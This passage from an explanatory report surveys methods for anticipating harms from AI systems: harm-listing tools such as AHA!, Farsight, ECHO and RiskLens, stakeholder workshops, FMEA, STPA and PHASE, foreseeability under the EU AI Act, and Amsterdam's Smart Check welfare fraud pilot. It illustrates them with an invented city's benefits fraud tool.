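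Several interviewees also worried that AHA! replaces the work of imagining harms with that of reviewing them. The experiments produced about 820 examples per system. At a minute each, reading them would take almost 14 hours, not counting the time to merge duplicates and decide what to do. Some interviewees asked for automatic severity scores to shorten the job. Another objected that any score would reflect somebody's values, a concern the researchers share.

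AHA!'s comparison between crowd workers and GPT-3 may no longer hold, because the crowd workers completed their vignettes in 2022 and today's models are far more capable than GPT-3. The reviewing problem has probably grown, since a current model can cheaply produce thousands of plausible harms.

### The Farsight trial

The AHA! interviews recorded what professionals thought of a list, but did not test whether using such a tool makes people better at finding harms themselves. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested this in a trial of Farsight, a tool that works inside the software where people write prompts for language models. It is meant for people who may never have considered harm. In interviews with ten Google employees beforehand, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

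Farsight displays a warning symbol, news reports about related AI incidents, and possible uses and harms that a language model suggests. In the full version, users can also expand, edit, and add to a diagram that branches from uses to stakeholders to harms. Farsight Lite leaves out the diagram and shows one direct stakeholder for each use.

The trial randomly assigned 42 Google employees to three tools, with 14 people using each. One group used the full version, another used the Lite version, and the third used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm modelling questions about uses and stakeholders with Shelby and colleagues' categories of harm. Everyone first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then used their assigned tool for up to 25 minutes on a system that detects toxic text. Finally, they spent up to ten minutes listing harms from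 an article summariser, again without help.

Wang and colleagues compared each person's first and last lists. On average, the last list had 2.42 more harms after the full version, 3.00 more after Farsight Lite, and 0.14 fewer after the guide. Three people in the guide group listed fewer harms than before, and the researchers suspect the guide had tired them. The researchers tested each group's change against zero and found both increases statistically significant, but they did not test the groups against one another on this measure. Each session lasted 60 or 90 minutes, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone would still list more harms a month later.

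Before using the tools, most participants started from technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the feature and for what. The full version had the strongest effect on how many participants considered indirect stakeholders and harms that follow from other harms. One participant described moving from "protecting the AI company" to considering end users.

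Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the harms for severity and likelihood without knowing which tool the participants had used. The average ratings did not change significantly in any group. If the additional harms were about as severe as the rest, a longer list contains a larger number of severe harms, which is a point in its favour. But the evidence for this is weak because the raters agreed with one another only slightly. Four of them were among the paper's authors, and none took part as someone the features might harm.

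A longer list shows that people can name more harms, at least for a while, but not that they have named the important ones. A team could list a dozen variations on the shift worker's lost payment and still overlook eligible people who stop applying. The count also depends on how people divide their entries. One person might list a missed rent payment, arrears and eviction as three harms, while another combines them into one scenario. A stronger test would compare the list with the harms that occur in use, or check whether the team changed its design. Neither was possible in the Farsight trial because the features were exercises.

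### ECHO: from harms back to development choices

A team can use a column headed "flags an honest application" to identify the shift worker's arrears, but not to find which of the provider's decisions caused the error. In ECHO, Tantalaki and colleagues try to link harms to such decisions by making each column a bias that can enter during development or deployment. Three of their five biases came up in the previous section: unrepresentative data, a poor stand-in for what the system should measure, and use in an unsuitable setting. The others are algorithmic bias, in which the model's design makes it less accurate for some groups, and evaluation bias, in which developers test the model on people unlike its eventual users or choose an unsuitable measure of success.

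The current version of the study, from 2026, applies ECHO to disease diagnosis and hiring, with four stakeholders in each domain. For diagnosis, they are the patient, marginalised groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution. The researchers paired each stakeholder with each of the five biases, which gave 40 vignettes. They drafted the vignettes with GPT-4 and refined them after a pilot. The annotators were 251 students at two European universities, most aged 18 to 25 and studying computer science or a related subject. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms for each from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' categories. GPT-4 answered the same questions about every vignette, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

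Most annotators expected patients to suffer worse health, and the share peaked at 80% when the bias came from an overly simple model. When a diagnostic system relied on a poor proxy, 79% expected it to stereotype groups of patients. For job applicants, annotators most often expected a lost opportunity, and the share reached 72% when developers had tested the system on the wrong people.

Tantalaki and colleagues then tested, for each of the eight stakeholders, whether the mix of harms varied with the type of bias. It clearly did for groups of patients, with a p-value of 0.001. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand studies. Four other p-values lay between 0.07 and 0.10, and count as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. For the remaining three stakeholders, the differences were not significant. Each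 vignette had only about 16 responses, so all the p-values are approximate.

The evidence linking particular biases to particular harms is weaker. The researchers report 23 such links for the five stakeholders with positive results. There were 205 possible links, so about ten would pass their threshold by chance. One of the strongest connects unrepresentative data with "technology-facilitated violence" against the developers of hiring systems, a harm that only 12% of the annotators had chosen. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that some participants picked this harm when the vignette depicted no violence. They present the links as perceptions, not as evidence that a bias causes a harm.

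Annotators working from a fixed list also can't name a harm missing from it, and the researchers had removed harms to social systems because they are hard to trace to a single development choice. A team would therefore get more use from ECHO's columns than from its percentages. In the invented city, the team could label a column "treats changes in income as a sign of fraud" and ask how this would affect each stakeholder. The team could then trace the shift worker's arrears to a signal that the provider could remove.

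### Workshops and scenario writing with the people affected

ECHO's students mostly imagined roles they had never held. Similarly, only 15% of the AHA! crowd workers who answered a question about it believed that AI had ever affected them adversely. A team can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the people its system will affect.

ORCAA's auditors do this through conversation. They describe the system as simply as possible and ask representatives of each group how it could fail for them, how that would harm them, and how they would benefit if it worked. In scenario writing, participants write the stories themselves. The *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* from CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, recommends asking future users for both good and bad outcomes because they know the goals and values of their field. Journalists, for example,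 would write scenarios about a tool for journalists. But the users of the invented tool are the city's officials, so a workshop for users alone would leave out the applicants, who have the most to lose.

The invented city might invite twelve people, including applicants with irregular earnings, a landlord and an adviser from a local advice centre. Staff explain that a flag stops payment for six weeks. Each participant writes down, week by week, what would happen in their household or work. The group compares the stories, and the team turns them into harm scenarios with the parts described in the previous section. The participants should check and correct the scenarios, since staff could easily reduce "I would borrow from my brother, who has already lent me money twice" to "financial strain".

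*Ethical Risk Assessment of AI in Practice Methodology* (Murashova, Saplacan Lindblom and colleagues, 2025) describes a Norwegian project that developed and tried a method of this kind with public and private organisations. The method combines an established way of analysing security risks with the Story Dialogue Method, in which people discuss an issue through stories from their own experience. The researchers concluded that ethical risk assessment is feasible in practice, though a feasible method could still miss important harms. They also identified power relationships as a problem for the design. In the invented workshop, an applicant may hesitate to criticise the officials who decide her claim, so the city could ask the advice centre to run the applicants' session without officials in the room.

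There is some evidence that lay people name different harms from experts. Tantalaki and colleagues write that lay people may reveal everyday consequences that experts overlook. They cite a large scenario-writing project on generative AI in the news (Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) and work in which participants reflected on broader scenarios (Mun and colleagues, 2024). The AHA! interviews also support this view, since experienced professionals had missed harms on the list, although GPT-3 had written part of it. This doesn't mean that lay people are better judges overall. A team that consults only one group will have an incomplete list, because a shift worker knows what six weeks without payment does to a household and a data specialist knows that an income record may be two months out of date.

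Workshops cost more than generated lists. Wang and colleagues gave each participant in a 90-minute session an average of $62, and paying twelve people at that rate would cost about $750. The invented city would also have to pay for staff time, a room, interpreters and childcare, and might need weeks to find participants. Even a well-resourced research team may decide against involving affected people. Wang and colleagues had researchers rate the harms instead, citing limits on time and resources. People with unpredictable shifts may find it hardest to attend, and some participants will have to talk about debt in front of strangers. Still, the invented tool stops 6,000 weeks of payments a year, so the expense would be small by comparison if a workshop led the city to shorten the checks or keep paying during them.

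ORCAA's staff concede that a workshop can't feasibly include a representative of every perspective, and that new groups and concerns emerge over time. In the invented city, the hardest people to invite are those who decide not to apply. An adviser who meets them could describe their situation, but only at second hand.

A more serious objection is that participation can be token. Suppose the city signs the contract, fixes the six-week stop, and then invites twelve applicants to discuss the tool. Nothing they say can change the decision, but the city can announce that it consulted applicants. This may be worse than holding no workshop, because it takes up their time and makes them appear to support a plan they may have opposed.

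The city can commit in advance to holding the workshop before it signs the contract and to stating which decisions are still open, such as whether to keep paying during a check. It can also commit to publishing every harm that participants raise, together with its response. Outsiders could then see whether the workshop had any effect. The ethical matrix helps here by keeping disagreements visible. According to the Food Ethics Council, researchers who used it in consultations on Norwegian fisheries valued it for showing how a decision affects different stakeholders without giving a false impression of consensus.

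This reply does not satisfy people who believe that those at risk should share in the decision, since the city still makes the final decision. However, the commitments do protect the list of harms. If the city rejects an applicant's scenario, the scenario stays in the risk register with the city's reason, which the applicant can dispute.

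## Listing harms by asking how the system can go wrong

Safety engineers usually start from the system and ask how it could hurt someone, whereas people using an ethical matrix start from people and ask what each could lose. AI researchers have borrowed two of the engineers' methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for harm in the way people, software and institutions control one another, including harm that occurs when nothing has failed.

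### FMEA

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, on military equipment, spacecraft and nuclear power plants. A team can apply it to a whole product, a single component or a process. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps:

1. List what the system has to do, or the steps of the process.
2. For each one, list the failure modes, which are the ways it can go wrong.
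3. Describe the effect of each failure.
4. Identify its cause.
5. Note the existing controls, which are whatever would detect the failure.

The team then scores each failure and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number, which helps it decide what to fix first.

Standard prompts make the second step easier. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) looked for functions that stopped altogether, worked only partly, went too far or did something unintended. Suppose the invented benefits tool begins by retrieving an applicant's income record. It could retrieve nothing, an old record, the records of people who no longer live with her, or a stranger's record. The old record gives this row, set out as a list:

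| Part of the FMEA | Entry for the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Process step | The tool retrieves the applicant's income record |
| Failure mode | The record is two months out of date |
| Effect | It shows wages from a job she has lost, which contradict her application. The tool places her among the 1,000, the city stops payment for six weeks, and she cannot pay the rent |
| Cause | Employers report wages late, and the tool does not check the record's date |
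| Existing control | An official can dismiss the flag but sees only the rank, so would probably miss the error |

The row suggests two cheap remedies. The provider could make the tool reject old records, or the official's screen could show the date.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that an FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time. Each row also has to begin with a failure, so a team may write nothing about a step that works as planned.

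### STPA

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which no part failed. Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars on board would not start at port. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as every car on a ferry does. To account for accidents like this, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing failures. STPA puts that idea into practice in four steps.

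The team first lists the losses, meaning anything stakeholders value and would find unacceptable to lose. It then draws a system boundary around what the system's designers and operators can control. A hazard is a condition inside this boundary that will lead to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, cannot control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

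In the invented city, one loss is that a household cannot pay for rent or food. The system boundary includes the tool, the officials, the team that files documents and the payment rules, but not landlords or employers. The hazard is that the city is withholding money from an eligible household. Reversing the hazard gives the first safety constraint, that the city must not withhold money from eligible households. The assessment team adds a second constraint because no check is perfect. If the city does withhold such money, it must notice and pay before the household falls behind.

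The second step is to draw a control diagram, which places each controller (a person, a team or a piece of software) above whatever it controls. Downward arrows show control actions, such as instructions, and upward arrows show feedback. The table lists the main arrows for the invented city.

| Controller | Controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud manager | Officials | Orders 1,000 checks a year, each with a review after six weeks | Number of checks completed |
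| Official | Payment office | Stops or restarts payment | Confirmation |
| Official | Applicant | Asks for documents | None directly; the documents go to the records team |

Every controller also has a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs shook when they unfolded, and the sensors sent the same signal as for a touchdown. The computer's process model then showed the lander on the ground, so the computer shut down the engines. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the lander was still 40 metres up. The sensors were known to send such signals, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements.

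In the third step, the team asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the official's decision to withhold payment.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The official does not withhold payment from a fraudster |
| Given | The official withholds payment from an honest applicant with no savings |
| Wrongly timed | The official stops payment the day before the rent is due, before asking for any documents |
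| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The official keeps withholding payment after the applicant has proved that she is eligible |

In the fourth step, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. In a scenario for the last row of the table, the tool flags a shift worker because her income changes every month, as its specification requires. An official opens the check the same day and asks for payslips. She sends them within a week, and the records team files them five days later, which meets its target. The official opens the file on the review date, six weeks after the check began, sees that she is eligible and restarts payment.

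Everyone followed the rules, and the tool did what the city bought it to do. But the payslips needed as proof sat in the file for 30 days while the applicant fell behind on her rent. Nobody told the official that they had arrived, so they were still missing from the official's process model. The control diagram shows this gap as a missing feedback arrow.

The team turns the scenario into a safety requirement. For example, the records team must alert the official on the day it files the documents, and the official must decide within two working days. The shift worker would then get her payments back after about two weeks instead of six. A more accurate tool would flag fewer honest people but would not shorten the wait for those it still flagged.

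Writing loss scenarios is the most open-ended part of the method. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for them because beginners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

### What practitioners thought

For the 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed or researched the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies: 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten minutes, so the results are first impressions.

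Participants liked having an ordered procedure, since they described much of their existing work as improvised. Several already did something like FMEA when they tried to imagine how a product might go wrong. Participants also liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses, which one product manager called "much more user oriented".

Participants also noted that FMEA covers the effect of a failure but not whom it affects, and they wondered how much to protect the company and how much to protect its users or society. Some thought STPA's loops of control and feedback were too simple to represent social relationships. Participants doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

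The main obstacles were organisational. Companies judged product teams by what they launched, and an assessment could delay a launch. Ethical review was sometimes optional, and people who found a problem did not always have the authority to fix it. STPA would take more work than FMEA because its concepts were unfamiliar and several teams would have to cooperate. Its second step requires a model of the entire AI system, and one research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write one down. A product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".

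These interviews are more than four years old, but the problem remained in 2025, when *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reported that practitioners seldom try to anticipate hazards.

### Using both methods on the same system

Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image generators. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such systems. The lead author then did an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages. The last stage concerned a filmmaker using a generator to make storyboards for a client.

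| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the finished product | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but this doesn't mean the methods are equally good. The researchers did not try to make the lists exhaustive, and failure modes and unsafe control actions are different kinds of things.

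With both FMEA and STPA, the researchers noticed that a filter for removing foreign-language text might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The generator might then work badly for artists from those groups. Only STPA exposed problems between teams. For instance, the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. An FMEA of the filter would probably miss this because the filter itself would be working correctly.

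FMEA was particularly thorough on the steps of a process. One row describes a prompt filter that works for English but lets through Arabic written in Latin letters. The researchers suggest that the people who run a process do its FMEA, and that someone with an overview of the teams and models do the STPA. They would start STPA earlier, because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a single part.

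This comparison has weaknesses. The same person did both analyses from the same material, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They present the work as an illustration rather than a complete analysis.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, make a much stronger claim for it. They write that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. Sulaman and colleagues' results contradict the first part of that claim. They used FMEA and STPA to analyze a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen were found by both methods, eight only by FMEA and nine only by STPA, so a team using STPA alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards.

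Sulaman and colleagues found that STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. They attribute this to its prompts about actions that come too late or not at all. Neither analysis found any human errors, perhaps because the driver does little in this system. A benefits office depends far more on people, so the car study may understate what STPA would add there.

The methods don't clearly differ in how long they take either. In the text-to-image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours on all six analyses, plus the workshops and interviews. In a larger STPA with five control actions, each unsafe in four ways, and two to five loss scenarios for each of those ways, a team would have 40 to 100 scenarios to write and review.

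Language models may reduce this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that the effort STPA requires, not its value, limits its use, and presents a language-model tool to help with the analysis. The paper also applies STPA to the tool itself, which brings new hazards, such as emailing a report that still has unresolved errors.

For the invented city, the results support using both methods on different parts of the problem. STPA suits the chain from the flag to the restarted payment, which passes through several teams. The provider could use FMEA on the steps the tool uses to produce its ranking. Neither method is good for finding the eligible people who never apply, because no part fails and no arrow in the diagram reaches them. An ethical matrix could at least list them as an affected group.

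### PHASE, a version of STPA for AI

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. The most detailed guide for AI in general is PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) developed it in *From Silos to Systems* by carrying out STPA on three real projects with different types of model. They drew three system boundaries in each project, mostly around stages of development and use, which gave nine control diagrams in total.

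The first project was a linear regression model that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in pre-term infants. A Dutch hospital was running it in the background, without clinicians acting on its output. The researchers worked from a published paper and conversations with the model's developers. They found that the model's place in the control diagram depended on hospital policy. An alarm is feedback to physicians if they may ignore it, but if they must act on it, the model controls the physicians, even though the hospital calls it decision support.

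The second was a Canadian research project on insulin dosing for people with diabetes. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The lead author analysed it over several months with two specialists in the technique. The software sets the dose and the pump delivers it with no person in between, so the software is clearly a controller. For the running device, the analysts listed 17 unsafe control actions, all of which concerned too much or too little insulin. None related directly to a social or ethical risk. The analysts saw an ethical problem only when they moved the boundary to the design of the model, where developers might train it on simulated patients who do not represent some groups.

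The third project returned to text-to-image tools and drew on the earlier interviews and workshops. The researchers set the boundary around making and sharing one storyboard, where somebody chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish. A boundary around the model would have been of little use, because developers could neither see nor directly control what it had learned. A boundary around "use" would have been too vague, because people can use a generator for almost anything.

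PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but changes how analysts carry them out. It extends the list of losses to social harms, drawing partly on Shelby and colleagues' categories. It allows a component to be a controller in one setting but not in another. It also adds loss scenarios in which the system's capabilities change after release. For example, an update might make the invented city's tool rely on new income signals after the city has designed its safeguards around the old ones.

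Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE:

- Analysts can find hazards that arise between parts. The sepsis model might pass an audit on its own, while a clinician who trusts it too much still misdiagnoses an infant.
- Social causes and social harms enter the analysis from the start.
- Analysts can trace a harm back to whoever could prevent it, whether that is the data team, the model's developers or the clinician.
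- A team can update the diagram as the system or the organisation changes, and look for new hazards.

The first and third claims follow fairly directly from drawing the diagram, and the hypothetical delay over payslips shows how they would work. The insulin case counts against the second, because the analysts had listed loss of quality of life, including autonomy, and still found only dosing errors in the running device. There is little evidence for the fourth, because none of the three cases covered years of use.

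The study does not measure whether analysts find more harms, or more severe ones, with PHASE than with another method. The lead author conducted the analyses, wrote the guide and, with the co-authors, identified the benefits. They checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and revised the guide after trying it with graduate students. But unlike the Farsight trial, the study had no control group, and it did not compare its findings with harms that later occurred.

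### Disagreement about what counts as a loss

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. People often disagree about the harms of AI, and the method's results depend on which losses the team lists at the start. Suppose the invented city's finance director lists only public money paid to fraudsters. Restarting payment before an official completes the check would then count as unsafe. A team that followed every step correctly would require payment to stay stopped for the full six weeks, which is the opposite of the earlier requirement.

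FMEA has a similar problem, because a team can only recognise a failure if it has decided what the system is for. If the tool's job is to flag 1,000 applications a year, flagging 990 is a failure, but the team may not notice that the tool could stop an honest family's payment until someone asks about effects.

Rismani and colleagues accept that AI harms are contested and that analysts' values affect the outcome. They reply that PHASE starts with a written list of losses, so stakeholders have to discuss the list and anyone can see and challenge an omission. They do not claim the list will be complete, and they suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare results.

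The reply is reasonable, but it works only if someone who would object sees the list in time. An applicant would notice at once that the finance director had left out the rent, but a second analyst from the finance department might not. The city could show the list of losses to its workshop of applicants before anyone draws a control diagram.

People can agree on a list of harms and still disagree about whether the system should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. FMEA or STPA might make this software slightly safer, but neither would resolve the objection that gender classification should not be automated at all.

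## Which harms can be foreseen, and how complete a list is

A team that has used an ethical matrix, FMEA and STPA may have dozens of harm scenarios and still not know how many it has missed. Nobody can list every harm in advance, but a team can still be at fault for missing some, and it can roughly estimate how many remain unlisted.

### What "foreseeable" means

A harm is foreseeable if a competent team making a reasonable effort could have identified it from the information available at the time. Such a harm is foreseeable even if the organisation never looked for it. The team does not have to predict exactly who will suffer the harm. In the invented city, anyone who knows that checks stop payment for six weeks can foresee that some shift workers will miss their rent, even though nobody can say which ones.

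The EU AI Act makes this a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, which include some tools for hiring and public benefits. Under *Article 9*, providers must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

*Article 3*, in the same European Commission edition, defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's page for *Recital 65*, which explains the rule, uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour".

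Misuse in this sense does not require bad intent. Suppose the invented tool's instructions require officials to read an application before opening a check. An official with 1,000 checks to complete each year may open one for every flag without reading anything, and the provider should expect this. Other AI systems can also cause errors. If many applicants use the same chatbot to fill in the form, the tool might mistake their similar wording for organised fraud.

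The Act does not specify how predictable a behaviour must be, so it is debatable, for example, whether the provider should foresee that the city's housing office will use the ranking for its waiting list. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider of the invented tool could argue that the six-week stop is the city's rule and outside the provider's control, although it could still warn the city about it. A list that satisfies the law may therefore be shorter than an ethical assessment needs.

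### Why a harm is missing from the list

Some harms are missing from the list because nobody could have foreseen them. Two systems may interact in a new way, or people may respond to a new tool in a way that nobody could have predicted from a survey. The team will not find such harms by brainstorming more, so the most it can do is limit the damage by starting with a small, reversible trial and watching the results.

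More often, somebody outside the team already knows about the problem. An adviser at the invented city's advice centre may have seen for years that employers take three weeks to send payslips. The team could learn this by asking, or by reading about what happened elsewhere.

A team may also know about a harm and leave it off the list. For example, an analyst might raise the problem of unpaid rent, and a manager might delete the entry because it would delay the launch or because rent is the housing office's responsibility. Better methods for imagining harms do not solve this problem, but outside readers might help if they can see what the team rejected and why.

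After a harm occurs, an organisation that ignored the risk has a reason to say that nobody could have predicted it. Outsiders are biased the other way, because a harm looks more predictable once it has happened.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud involved several of these problems. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. It was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to send to investigators. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the project, drawing on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

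The city prepared thoroughly. Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The model's entry in the Netherlands' public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of its effects on data protection and human rights, a general AI impact assessment and a risk scan. One official would confirm each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The city also consulted its data protection officer, an external privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

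Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. The council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

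Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on about a year of past applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city changed the weight of past cases in the training data, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared.

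A bias test detects only the kind of bias it measures. The city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It could instead have compared the share of flags that were wrong in each group. By that measure, the original model was worse for Dutch applicants, since 40% of its flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

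In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. In November the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot, saying he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the work had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

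Some of this was foreseeable. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model that learns from such data will probably flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score needed for a flag.

Amsterdam could also have foreseen the effect on parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that the correction for nationality had widened the gap. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. Yet Amsterdam had once used a fraud scorecard that counted parenthood as a risk factor, and in 2023 Lighthouse Reports had found bias against parents in Rotterdam's system. Amsterdam later supplied the figures on parents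 for the journalists' analysis, so it could presumably have run the test itself.

The reversal of the bias is the harm least likely to have been foreseeable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that the correction might leave hidden bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. He was right to distrust the correction, but he did not predict that the model would become biased against Dutch applicants, and Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why it did. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says more generally in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred.

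The city deserves credit for deciding in advance what to measure in the pilot and for stopping when the results were bad. However, the burden of finding out fell on real applicants. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. The Participation Council had objected to this kind of experiment, and no bias test could have answered its objection. Stopping the pilot also didn't end the bias, because the city returned to caseworkers, who by its own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

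### Learning from past incidents

Once a harm has happened and been reported, a team building a similar system can no longer call it unforeseeable. The Pulitzer Center's account mentions nearly 35,000 Dutch parents whom the authorities wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, and 40,000 people whom Michigan falsely accused of unemployment fraud. After these cases, the provider of the invented tool could hardly claim to be surprised by false accusations on a large scale.

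An incident is useful once the team works out what caused it and whether the same cause is present in its own system. The Dutch accusations pushed families into debt. The team in the invented city would ask how a wrongful check could lead to debt there, and would find a different route, in which the rent falls due while payment is stopped. It would then ask what could interrupt that chain. An incident in another field can be just as informative if the cause is the same.

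Public databases make incidents easier to find. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository collect them directly. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups news reports. Allmendinger and colleagues combined all three, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

These databases rely on media coverage, so they overrepresent incidents at large, English-speaking companies and miss anything journalists did not hear about. Official reporting does not make up for this, because the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the invented city's housing office quietly moved high-ranked applicants down its waiting list, newspapers probably wouldn't report it.

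### RiskLens

Thousands of incidents are on record, so a team needs help finding the relevant ones. Farsight, the prompt-writing tool described earlier, picks news reports whose text resembles the user's prompt. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) try to improve on this by also comparing features of the product and the incident. They collected 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new technology products.

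GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, described every product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use, the scale of operation and the intended users. To compare a product with an incident, RiskLens adds up a fixed weight for each feature they share, an amount that rises with the similarity of their descriptions, and a constant. It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Type of technology has the largest weight, followed by field of use. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, together with invented scenarios for the product, risk ratings and suggested safeguards.

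GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as relevance to the context, and the researchers trained the weights until the scores came close to its average ratings.

The researchers tested RiskLens against a simpler method that uses only text similarity. For 50 products that the model had not seen in training, GPT-4o compared one incident from each method and chose the more relevant. It chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%. On 150 products from the following twenty months, the rate was 85.3%. The rate was 91.4% after the researchers added 13 features that users suggested, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

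These win rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o both supplied the relevance labels and judged the comparisons. RiskLens, unlike its rival, had been trained to imitate GPT-4o's ratings, so it would probably have won even if those ratings were wrong. One researcher judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the answers, which agreed with GPT-4o's on 86%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers had built the system themselves. The rise to 91.4% is also hard to interpret, because they changed the judging criteria at the same time as the features.

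In one of the comparisons that RiskLens lost, the product was a business platform that helps companies act on time-critical information. Text similarity found a case in which naviHealth, a US company, used AI to deny insurance cover to patients who reportedly still needed care. RiskLens returned a case about ChatGPT collecting users' conversations. GPT-4o chose the naviHealth case because it involved automated decisions with serious consequences. A team assessing a benefits tool, such as the invented city's, would want that case too, but could miss it by searching only for incidents with the same technology in the same field.

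Tang and colleagues also watched 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers who already knew AI, use RiskLens. Each drew a plan for assessing the risks of a product, explored the incidents, and revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One participant said a rating that began as "a gut feeling" became easier to defend with real cases to point to. But the study had no control group, and only the participants rated the plans. People who spend up to two hours improving a plan will probably think it has improved, whatever tool they use.

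The participants' objections may be the more useful result. One pointed out that a privacy incident might not apply to a company that already obtains informed consent. A similarity score doesn't settle whether an incident applies, so the team has to judge, and it can wrongly include or exclude one. For example, it may dismiss a relevant incident because it trusts a safeguard that isn't followed in practice.

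### What companies disclose to investors

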